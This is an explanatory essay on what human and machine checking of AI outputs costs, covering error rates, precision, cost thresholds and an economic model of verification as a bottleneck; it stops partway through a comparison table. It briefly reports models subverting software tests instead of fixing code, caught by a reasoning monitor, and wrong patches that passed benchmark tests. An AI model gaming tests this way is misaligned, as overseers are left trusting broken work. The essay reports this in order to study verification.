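# Human and machine checking of AI outputs: what each costs, and whether models can verify their own work

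## What a check is and how to price it

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other work on request. Some of what they produce is wrong, and the errors usually look much like the rest. So before anyone relies on an output, a person or a machine has to check it, which means deciding whether it is right.

A skilled person may spend minutes or hours checking an AI output. Another model call can take seconds and cost a few cents, which is a reason to have models check each other's work or their own. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each checker is wrong and on the consequences of its mistakes.

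From here on, the *generator* is the model that produced the output, and the *checker* is the person, model or program that accepts or rejects it. The usual term for a checker in research papers is "verifier".

### Who or what can check

The most readily available checker is the model that produced the output. In *self-verification*, a model judges whether its own output is correct, without outside information. If it then revises the output, that is *self-correction*. People usually ask for a self-check in the same conversation, where the model still has the request, its intermediate reasoning and every earlier turn in its context. A *fresh-context check* uses the same model in a new session without that conversation.

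*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared these arrangements using Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script. One reviewing session had the full history, another had the original prompt and the finished piece, and a third had only the finished piece. The session with only the finished piece found 27% of the planted errors, and the one with the full history found 28%. These two sessions did not differ significantly on Song's combined measure of errors found and false alarms raised. How much a checker can see is therefore a separate matter from how well it checks. Some software has moved to fresh contexts anyway. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a tool that uses models to inspect code changes, and its local review command now runs in its own context window, whereas earlier versions ran it inside the user's conversation.

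A *cross-model check* uses a different model from the generator. Choosing that model by its test scores is risky. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. When they reviewed a third model's drafts, however, one finished with 51 more correct answers than the other. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the generator (*correlated errors*).

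An *external check* relies on something outside any language model's judgement, such as the result of running the code, a proof checker or a source document. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes programs that match a final answer against an answer key and programs that execute the output, for example by running tests on code. Such programs are cheap and repeatable, but each verifies only something narrow. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem somebody meant to solve.

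*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) classes human inspection as "strong" verification because a person brings context and domain knowledge that may never have been written down. The paper uses human inspection as the standard for judging cheap, "weak" checks. This is a simplifying assumption, since people miss errors too.

How much easier an answer is to check than to produce depends on the task. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes moments, much less time than solving the puzzle, but checking an answer to a factual question takes roughly the knowledge needed to answer it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checks by language models improved results more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual recall.

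### Two ways to be wrong

A checker's *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. It is often easier to work with t, the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, which is one minus the false rejection rate. Both error rates depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the goal was valid reasoning.

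Some checkers more often reject correct answers, while others more often accept wrong ones. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2". Among the results Gupta and Joshi collect, one rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers on the same set accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong code. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

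Neither rate tells a user what share of the outputs that passed are right. That share is the *precision*, and it depends on the generator as well as the checker. Suppose the generator is right with probability p. Out of N outputs, pN are correct, and the checker accepts ptN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and the checker accepts (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances, N cancels:

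precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If t equals f, the formula returns p, so a checker that passes right and wrong outputs at the same rate adds nothing. Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and p the "verifier gain". The language-model checker from the MATH-500 result has t = 0.838 and f = 0.336. Its precision is 95.7% when the generator is right 90% of the time, but 71.4% when the generator is right half the time.

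That calculation holds the checker's error rates fixed when the generator changes, but in practice they can change too. Gupta and Joshi cite a model checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. An error rate that a vendor measured on last year's generator may therefore be a poor estimate for this year's.

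Retrying does not compensate for a high f either. A common procedure has the generator try again until the checker accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues note that the accuracy of the accepted answer then levels off at the precision. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had made the same point about code that must pass tests, where more attempts do not lower the chance that a wrong answer passes. Once they counted the harm from accepted wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

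### Scores and thresholds

Many checkers return a score, and an output passes if its score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong outputs but also more correct ones. Researchers evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold by using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two correct outputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct output scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

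In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) applied this measure to models' stated confidence in their own work on financial documents. The average for summaries of real public filings was 0.52, so a reviewer who started with the least confident claims would have done hardly better than one who picked claims at random.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks outputs. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, outputs that score 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Calibration alone is of little use because, as Kiyani and colleagues observe, a checker that gives every output the same score, equal to the overall share of correct outputs, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. A calibrated score that also spreads outputs towards 0 and 1 can be used to decide which ones a person needs to see. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy then has two thresholds.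 It accepts outputs that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the strong check.

To see where the thresholds come from, suppose a flawless human check costs $20, a missed error costs $500 and throwing away a correct output costs $100. Accepting an output with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × $500, which is less than $20 only when s is above 0.96. Rejecting it has an expected cost of s × $100, which is less than $20 only when s is below 0.2. Outputs with scores between 0.2 and 0.96 go to the person. At these prices, a machine check saves much human time only if most of its scores fall outside that range.

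### The full bill

Besides the fee for the check, which is the figure people usually quote, a buyer pays for rework after a rejection, effort spent on false alarms, and damage from errors the check misses.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks in 44 occupations, gives figures for the first two items. An expert's own work on a task cost $361 on average. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. The study calculates the cost of trying the model once by adding the model's fee, the cost of the review, and the cost of having the expert do the task whenever the model's version falls short. Experts preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time, so its cost is about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. That makes using GPT-5 1.18 times cheaper than using the expert alone, compared with 474 times cheaper when only fees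 are counted.

Newer models fail less often, which shrinks the last term but not the $86 for review. On these figures, even a model whose every attempt passed would cost about $87 a task, roughly a quarter of the expert's price, unless review got cheaper. The formula also assumes the reviewer's verdict is correct, so it has no term for a bad deliverable that passes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

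False alarms are harder to price. In Song's experiment, the fresh-context reviewer raised 4.5 findings per piece, 3.1 of which matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real faults, but someone has to read them all to find out. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the launch announcement for its paid review service, gives a much lower rate, with engineers marking under 1% of findings incorrect. That figure counts only the false alarms engineers reported and leaves out the bugs the tool missed. A machine check can also cost far more than a few cents. The service's reviews average $15 to $25 and take about 20 minutes, and a person still has to decide whether to approve the code.

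To price errors that go undetected, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest perhaps $1 for a shop's search engine and more than $100 for medical notes. For a medical diagnosis, they calculate $333 by multiplying a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that a diagnostic error ends in a lawsuit. This figure covers only malpractice payouts, so including the harm to patients who never sue would raise it.

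### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm has 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A human checker costs $20 per output and catches 80 of the errors, while a model costs $0.05 per output and catches 50. For now, neither rejects any correct output.

The person costs $20,000 and misses 20 errors, while the model costs $50 and misses 50. Using the person therefore costs an extra $19,950 and catches 30 more errors, or $665 for each additional error caught. The person is the better choice if a missed error costs more than $665.

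Dividing the person's whole bill by all the errors they catch gives $250 an error, which is the right figure if the alternative is no check at all. But the model already catches 50 errors at a dollar each, so the firm should work out what the person's additional 30 cost. At Zellinger and Thomson's figure of $333 for a diagnosis, the person is worth paying for if the alternative is no check, but not if the alternative is the model.

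The model can also make false rejections. If it rejects 90 correct outputs along with the 50 errors it catches, the firm sends all 140 to the person, who catches 80% of the errors among them. The human checks cost $2,800, which raises the total from $50 to $2,850, and $1,800 of that pays for checking correct outputs. The person catches 40 of the 50 errors and accepts the other 10. Together with the 50 errors the model accepted, 60 slip through. Having the person check everything would cost $17,150 more and stop 40 more errors, so the break-even loss falls to about $429 per error.

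| Arrangement | Bill for checks | Errors that slip through | Precision | Bill plus losses at $500 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 100 | 90.0% | $50,000 |
| Person checks everything | $20,000 | 20 | 97.8% | $30,000 |
| Model alone, no false rejections | $50 | 50 | 94.7% | $25,050 |
| Model, then person on the 140 rejected | $2,850 | 60 | 93.8% | $32,850 |

Adding the person after the model raised the number of missed errors from 50 to 60. A person who sees only rejected outputs cannot catch errors the model accepted, and this one let ten errors back in by overturning correct rejections. The $2,800 spent on the person reduces rework, because the firm redoes only 40 of the 140 rejected outputs. If a missed error costs $100, the ten extra errors add $1,000, for a total of $3,800. Spread over the 100 redos avoided, that is $38 each, so the person is worth adding if redoing an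 output costs more than $38.

The example leaves out rework and delay, and it assumes that the person never rejects a correct output. It assigns every error the same cost, although experts in the GDPval study rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, and a few of those could cost more than all the rest combined. It also assumes that the person catches 80% of errors in the rejected pile, the same rate as in the full set, but the errors a model flags may well be easier to catch. The result also depends on the five-cent fee. At $15 a check, the bottom of Anthropic's range, the first break-even would drop from $665 to about $167.

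The largest omission may be the cost of learning the error rates. To know that the model catches half of all errors, the firm needs outputs that it already knows to be wrong. If one output in ten is wrong, finding 50 of them takes about 500 human checks, or $10,000 at the example's price, even if the person misses none. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) includes these human calibration labels in the cost of using a model to help estimate another model's accuracy, and shows that if the checking model is noisy enough, direct human labelling is the better choice however expensive it is. The expense also continues after the first round. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) run the costly check on a small random share of the outputs that the cheap checker has accepted, since otherwise nobody would learn that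 it had become too lenient.

Even then, the reference answers can be wrong. In Ahuja's study, one answer key contained a mistake. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. None of the automatic safeguards detected the problem, and Ahuja found it only by following up a result that looked implausible.

People who disagree about who should check AI outputs mostly disagree about the sizes of these quantities. One view is that human checking is the scarce and costly step, and that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents the strongest form of this view. A second view is that models can do most of the checking at little cost and leave people only a few doubtful cases. A third is that a machine check deserves trust only to the extent that it rests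 on something outside the model, such as a test, a proof checker or a source document.

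## The view that human checking is the scarce and costly step

If AI models can produce work almost for free but only people can check it reliably, the amount of trustworthy work depends on how much people can check. Catalini and colleagues, three business-school researchers, build an economy-wide model on this idea. Their working paper concerns the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task. They write mostly about *agents*, AI systems that do long pieces of work with little supervision, and argue that the supply of human checking will soon limit growth more than the supply of intelligence does.

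They point to the order in which people took up AI. Chatbots, image generators and snippets of code came first, and a user can judge each in seconds. Catalini says in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview about the paper, that for many longer tasks the model can already do the work and checking is "the last mile and the final bottleneck". The pattern fits the theory, although early models were also best at short tasks.

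### Two cost curves

The model gives every task two costs. One is the cost to automate it:

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H measures how complicated the task is, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a firm's own records. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. Doubling the stock of knowledge as well cuts it to a quarter.

The other is the cost to verify the result:

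c_H = w(S) × t_fb / S

S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage of a checker with that experience, and t_fb is the *feedback latency*, the time until it becomes clear whether the output was right. This takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. The formula divides by S because an experienced checker can often predict the result without waiting for it. If feedback takes eight hours, a check by someone with S = 2 who earns $100 an hour costs $400.

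Computing power appears only in the first formula, so as it grows, automation gets cheaper but checking does not. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes human checking time as "fixed by biology". But this is an assumption of the model, not a result. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and they count such tools as shortening t_fb. If models can build or run those tools, more computing power lowers the cost of checking too. They answer that firms will invest too little in better checking, because each firm pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others.

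### Four zones

A firm hands a task to an agent if c_A is below the human wage, w. Someone checks the result if c_H is below the *verification budget*, B, which is the most anyone will pay to check that task. These two conditions sort all tasks into four zones. The everyday examples here are invented.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Drafting a routine email, which the sender reads before sending |
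| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Drawing up a retirement plan whose faults may take 20 years to appear |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking tap, where turning on the water settles the matter |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Bringing up a child |

To find the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone, the paper simplifies the cost to automate to i / K_C, where i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. An agent is then cheaper than a person whenever i is less than w × K_C, so the share of tasks that agents can take over, m_A, is w × K_C, up to a maximum of 1. On the other side, w × t_fb / S < B rearranges to t_fb < B × S / w. People can afford to check a task if the truth emerges within that time, and m_H is the share of tasks for which it does. The *verifiable share*, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions:

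s_v = share of tasks with i < w × K_C and t_fb < B × S / w

Suppose w is $100 an hour, S is 2 and B is $200, which puts the cut-off at four hours. Suppose also that the truth is known within four hours for half of all tasks, and that this is unrelated to how hard a task is to automate. If w × K_C is 0.6, agents can take over 60% of tasks, split evenly between the Safe Industrial Zone and the Runaway Risk Zone, with 30% of all tasks in each. If computing power then doubles, agents can take over all tasks, and each zone holds 50% of them. The unchecked share has risen from 30% to 50% although no check became more expensive, and more computing power cannot raise s_v above 50%.

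Firms use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because the firms keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms willing to pay more for checks. In the example, doubling B to $400 would move the cut-off to eight hours and bring more tasks into the safe zone.

### Why a faster expert can cost more

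Experience affects the cost to verify in two ways, since it makes the checker faster but also raises the wage. Suppose the wage grows as a power of experience, w(S) = w₀ × S^ζ. Substituting this into the formula gives:

c_H = w₀ × t_fb × S^(ζ − 1)

If ζ (zeta) is above 1, a check costs more when a more experienced person does it. Suppose ζ = 1.5 and it normally takes four hours to find out whether a task was done correctly. A junior checker with S = 1 needs all four hours and earns $50 an hour, so the check costs $200. An expert with S = 4 needs only one hour but earns eight times as much per hour (4 to the power 1.5), so her check costs $400. If ζ were 1, the two checks would cost the same, and if it were below 1, the expert's would cost less.

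Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease" and argue that it drives high-stakes expert work into the Runaway Risk Zone. They do not estimate ζ. The comparison also treats the two checks as equally good, but a buyer might pay the extra $200 for an expert who misses fewer errors.

The wage assumption is also in tension with one of the paper's remedies, which is to build experience through simulated practice. The core model holds the wage constant, so more experience always makes checking cheaper, but with ζ above 1 the same training makes each check more expensive. Both could be true if experts earn a premium because they are scarce, since training many of them at once would lower the premium. Catalini and colleagues do not model how wages respond, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

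They expect experts to become scarcer still. People learn to check work by doing it, so if agents take over the routine work of junior staff, fewer people will become experts. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d, where T_m is time spent on routine work, T_sim is time spent in simulated practice and d is the rate at which experience fades. Without simulated practice, halving routine work halves experience and, at a constant wage, doubles the cost of each check. As evidence they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding concerns jobs, and it will be years before anyone knows whether the decline leaves too few capable checkers.

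Experts who keep their jobs face the "codifier's curse", in which each correction they make becomes data for automating their own work. But the paper notes that records of rejected drafts and near misses make checking cheaper, so collecting this data could ease the shortage of checking as well as worsen it.

### Models as checkers

The obvious way round a shortage of human checkers is to have models do the checking. In the paper's account, the cost of a check then becomes the lower of two amounts:

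c_H* = min(w × t_fb / S, ξ / K_C)

ξ (xi) is the amount of computation a model needs for the check. As computing power grows, the second term falls towards zero, and eventually almost every task looks affordable to check. In the earlier example, a task with an eight-hour wait costs $400 to check, which is over the $200 budget, so nobody checks it. A model check at $2 fits the budget easily, and the firm now counts the task as verified.

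Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the model it checks. If the model's output contains a plausible fabrication, a checker trained on similar data is likely to miss it. Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that Catalini describes the result as a false sense of confidence.

The model represents this danger through *alignment*, τ (tau), a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. Human oversight raises it and unverified work lowers it, until it settles at:

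τ = T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm)

In the paper's model, the level at which alignment settles depends on three quantities. T_nm is the time people spend on steering and checking, and η (eta) is how quickly unverified work drifts from what people wanted. Δm, the *measurability gap*, is the share of tasks agents can take over minus the share people can afford to check (m_A − m_H). When models do the checking, the paper multiplies η by κ (kappa), a penalty for shared errors, which it assumes is much greater than 1. If T_nm = 0.2, η = 0.5 and Δm = 0.4, alignment settles at 0.5 without the penalty, at 0.4 if κ is 1.5, and at 0.09 if κ is 10.

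The argument therefore depends on the size of κ, which the paper assumes rather than measures. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but a correlation between errors does not convert directly into a multiplier on drift.

A value of κ above 1 also implies that a model check can do more harm than no check at all. A task that nobody would pay a person to check drifts at the rate η without a model check and at κ × η with one. This claim is stronger than it looks, because even a checker that shared all of the generator's blind spots would accept everything, which is no worse than having no checker. A checker that caught even a few errors would help, unless its false alarms did more harm than those errors.

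The harm must come from what happens after the check. A firm may drop human checks that it would otherwise have paid for, or give agents more work because the output appears verified. Models may also learn from each other's uncorrected mistakes, since the paper predicts that they will train increasingly on text written by other models. These dangers are plausible, but a firm could avoid the first two by adding model checks without cutting human ones or expanding its use of agents.

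The conclusion also depends on Δm still referring to what people can afford to check themselves. If cheap model checks count towards m_H, they can shrink Δm to zero, and multiplying it by κ then gives zero, however large κ is.

Catalini and colleagues see some role for model checks. They advise firms to check with models from different lineages, because variety reduces shared errors, and they accept that AI may be relied on to verify AI in the future. An experiment they cite supports this approach. Models learned to subvert software tests instead of fixing the code, and a second model detected this by monitoring their reasoning.

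### What the model counts as checking

The formula for c_H has no separate term for the time a person spends inspecting an output. Catalini and colleagues defend this by treating the cost as "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected". An investor may read a start-up's plan in a few hours but is then responsible for the decision for years. When a buyer wants someone to take responsibility for a piece of work, that liability is a real cost that an estimate based on reading time leaves out.

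But multiplying a wage by a waiting time is a poor way to measure the cost of responsibility. At $100 an hour and 2,000 working hours a year, a five-year wait costs $1 million, divided by S, yet a doctor can be responsible for thousands of past decisions while earning one salary. The cost of responsibility depends on how likely each decision is to go wrong and how much damage would follow, which is how Zellinger and Thomson arrived at $333 for a diagnosis. c_H includes neither quantity. The formula is also poorly suited to work such as a 300-page translation, where all the errors are present from the start and the cost comes from the time it takes to read it.

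Another theory paper, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), prices checking by effort instead. Like the GDPval calculation, it adds up the AI's fee, the check and any rework, but here the worker redoes the task only if the check finds an error:

expected cost = C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

Suppose the AI's fee, C_a, is $1 and its chance of being right, p_a, is 90%. Checking with effort s costs C_v(s) = $20 and detects an error with probability φ(s) = 80%, while doing the task by hand costs C_w = $100. The expected cost is $1 + $20 + 0.1 × 0.8 × $100, or $29. In this model, the worker chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and a long delay before the truth is known does not by itself rule a task out.

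The effort needed to check a piece of work also depends on how it is presented. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where the author structures an argument once but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A generator that laid out its reasoning clearly could make every later check easier, even if the checkers had no more experience and the truth took just as long to emerge.

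The paper's definition of human checking is a second problem. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a software test, the paper counts it as execution instead. Checking then means whatever machines cannot yet measure, so the claim that it stays human would hold even if machines took over nine-tenths of the checks people do today. The definition usefully isolates the judgement still needed after every test has passed, but it does not show how much of that judgement is needed or whether the amount is growing. The paper also applies the definition inconsistently, since it treats a compiler error as an example of very fast verification in its cost formula.

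It would help to separate work that is inherently hard to check from work that is hard to check only because tools are lacking. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on how firms assemble work from AI agents, makes this distinction. It argues that high checking costs discourage firms from combining agents' outputs, but that this effect should weaken as tools improve if the costs are high only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools. Catalini and colleagues would expect too little of this investment, but both predictions could be tested.

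### Evidence and criticism

Catalini and colleagues do not fit their model to data. They estimate neither the verification budget nor the share of today's AI output that people can afford to check, and their graphs use illustrative values. They also leave the full formal treatment of several extensions, including AI-led checking, to a later version. The model therefore predicts the direction in which costs and risks would move under its assumptions, but not by how much, and a firm could not use it to decide whether a $20 human check is worth buying. The paper does cite Google's DORA reports, which associate greater AI use with less stable software delivery. A shortage of checking would produce that pattern, but so might other changes that come with adopting AI.

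Published reactions have dealt more with the paper's broad message than with its equations. In *Import AI 447*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it a "fun paper" and takes its warnings seriously, but asks whether it is "theory slop". The economic theory seems to him to be there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument. He also thinks parts of the paper read like AI-generated text, though he concedes there is no real way to know. The acknowledgements thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for "scalable execution". Clark does not identify a faulty equation, but his complaint has some force, because several of the formal results follow almost immediately from the definitions. For instance, the verifiable share cannot exceed m_H because the tasks that meet two conditions cannot outnumber those that meet one of them.

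One of the Farsight interviewer's two objections to Catalini was that giving checkers more technology creates more technology to check. Catalini agreed that this can introduce new risks, but argued that well-designed tools reduce checkers' work by flagging anomalies, and that standard incident reports and audit logs would allow the market to price the remaining risk.

The other objection was that the theory reflects the habits of the software industry. Catalini replied that software comes first because its feedback is fastest, and that legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage could go through the same process. He said a field that looks hard to measure today is "one telemetry stack away from being legible tomorrow". He was warning professionals who believe their judgement protects them from automation. But if the quality of their work becomes that easy to measure, machines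 will also be able to do more of the checking.

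## The view that models can do most of the checking at little cost

The change Catalini warns professionals about would benefit anyone who pays to have work checked. The case for having models do most of the checking is strongest for work that is easier to check than to produce.

### When checking is easier than producing

A sudoku solver tries digits, runs into contradictions and backtracks. A person checking a finished grid only has to confirm that it matches the printed clues and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. One repeated digit in a row, column or box proves the grid wrong. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer, so someone who is bad at solving sudokus can still be very good at checking them.

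In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) collects examples of this gap. He writes that a team of engineers may spend years writing the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. The check is quick partly because it covers much less than the engineers' work did. Someone who clicks around can see that the pages load and the photos appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

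Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test.

The essay is hard to check because its claims are about things outside it. A checker can verify a sudoku solution using only the rules and clues on the page, but it has to find a source for each of the essay's factual claims. Longer essays are also harder to check. Suppose an essay makes 40 claims, all true, and a checker wrongly objects to 5% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one claim in 87% of such essays. A more lenient checker would raise fewer false alarms but miss more false claims.

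A flawed proof is hard to check because a bad step can look just like a good one. A checker who finds one bad step can reject the proof, but accepting it requires confirming every step, including those the author skipped as obvious. A reader who trusts the author on a bad step reaches the same false conclusion.

Wei suggests doing some of the work in advance. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests lets people judge a program without reading it line by line. This preparation is worthwhile when there are many attempts at the same question to check, as in model training. Wei is mainly interested in training, and his "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If he is right, models will improve fastest where their mistakes are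 easiest to catch, and a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be in work that is hard to check.

### Documents that arrive already checked

The economist Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that models will extend easy checking well beyond mathematics and code. He expects people to publish documents with a checklist on which several models confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. A legal memo might come with a check of its citations, and a tax return with a check against each of the tax authority's rules. He advises users to ask a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, as programmers already do when they ask for a program and a set of tests. Brand (2026), in *(Essentially) free verification of facts and skills*, expects similar checks in meetings, where software could look for internal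 documents that support or contradict a figure while someone is presenting it.

Cunningham calls a property *internal* if human judgement settles it, such as whether a joke is funny or an image looks good, and *external* if it depends on facts independent of human judgement, such as whether a medical treatment works. Internal properties are easy to verify and external ones are hard, so he expects an author's reputation to matter less for internal properties and more for external ones.

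His sample checklist contains both kinds. A model can judge readability from the text alone, but to confirm that the facts are accurate or the idea is new, it has to know or look up what is true and what others have written. Many of his other examples fall in between, because they compare one document with another. A model can check a tax return against the rules using only those two documents, but this may not reveal that the taxpayer left out half their income.

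Cunningham also asks whether models will make good work harder to recognise. Suppose readers see only q + p, a document's quality plus its polish. Good authors used to polish more, so polish was a useful sign of quality. If models give everyone polish, it no longer indicates quality, and readers fall back on reputation. Easy checks of q have the opposite effect, and Cunningham suspects that models may be better at refereeing than at writing. But this helps only if polish doesn't bias the model's judgments.

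His main economic argument is that cheap generation and cheap checking make each other more valuable. He compares them to two friends, one full of ideas and the other good at telling which ideas are any good. To formalise this, he borrows a search problem known as Pandora's box. Someone has n ideas of unknown value and can pay c to learn the true value of any one of them. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea turns out to be worth at least a cut-off, σ (sigma), or until the ideas run out, and then use the best one found. At the cut-off, one more check would gain on average exactly what it costs:

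average of max(X − σ, 0) = c

X is the value of an unchecked idea. If F(t) is the chance that an idea is worth less than t, the expected value of the whole search, after paying for the checks, is:

V = ∫₀^σ (1 − F(t)ⁿ) dt

Suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. If a check costs $8, the cut-off is $60, and the search is worth $42 with one idea and about $60 with ten. If a check costs 50 cents, the cut-off rises to $90, and the search is worth $49.50 with one idea and about $87 with ten. The nine extra ideas therefore add about $18 when a check costs $8 and nearly $38 when it costs 50 cents.

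In this model, every check reveals an idea's true value. A real checker sometimes overrates a bad idea, so the gain from ideas that cost little to generate depends on the checker's accuracy as well as its price, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found with repeated attempts at code. Cunningham partly allows for this. He recommends running tests, using a proof checker or giving the checklist to an independent model, none of which relies on the generator to evaluate its own work.

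### How fast the price is falling

The cost of having a model check an output depends on the price of *inference*, or running a trained model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. The estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating it as exact.

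*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of yearly price declines, ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline after adjusting for model quality, with prices roughly halving each year. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge.

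These findings are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's price per task also reflects how much computation newer models use. A firm satisfied with last year's standard of checking can expect its bill to drop sharply, but one that keeps moving to the newest reasoning model may pay as much as before. It may have to upgrade if its generator also improves and makes errors that are harder to spot.

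A 13-fold drop in price saves less than five cents on a five-cent machine check, which is trivial beside the $20 cost of a human check. The drop matters more for expensive machine checks, since it would cut a $66 check to about $5. It also lets a buyer get a much better checker for the same few cents.

### Model graders against human graders

Several studies have compared the cost of checking by models and by people. An early one, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), introduced SAFE, a system that splits a long answer into single facts and has a language model check each one using Google Search. On about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had already labelled, SAFE agreed with the workers 72% of the time. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76.

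*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of a much harder check. In this OpenAI benchmark, AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. The model judge works through a rubric, a list of specific requirements that averages 416 per paper, and also sees the results of running the agent's code on a fresh machine. It costs $66 an attempt, or about 16 cents per requirement. More expensive judges were not reliably better, since GPT-4o cost $120 an attempt and matched the experts less well than o1-mini, which cost $72.

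*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared how closely GPT-4.1 and employees with no special expertise matched experts' marks. Administrative assistants graded school essays, and research assistants graded answers to specialist biology questions.

The newest comparison, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, uses GPT-6 Astra. They asked models to explain why an image was or wasn't persuasive, then had a judge decide whether the image supported the explanation. They compared the judge's verdicts with the majority of three online raters. In pricing the human raters' work, they assumed that each rater needs one minute and left out recruitment and training.

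| Study | Item graded | Human price per item | Model price per item | Result | Whose verdict counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | A long answer | $4.00 (crowd workers) | $0.19 | 72% agreement on single facts | The researchers, for 100 disagreements |
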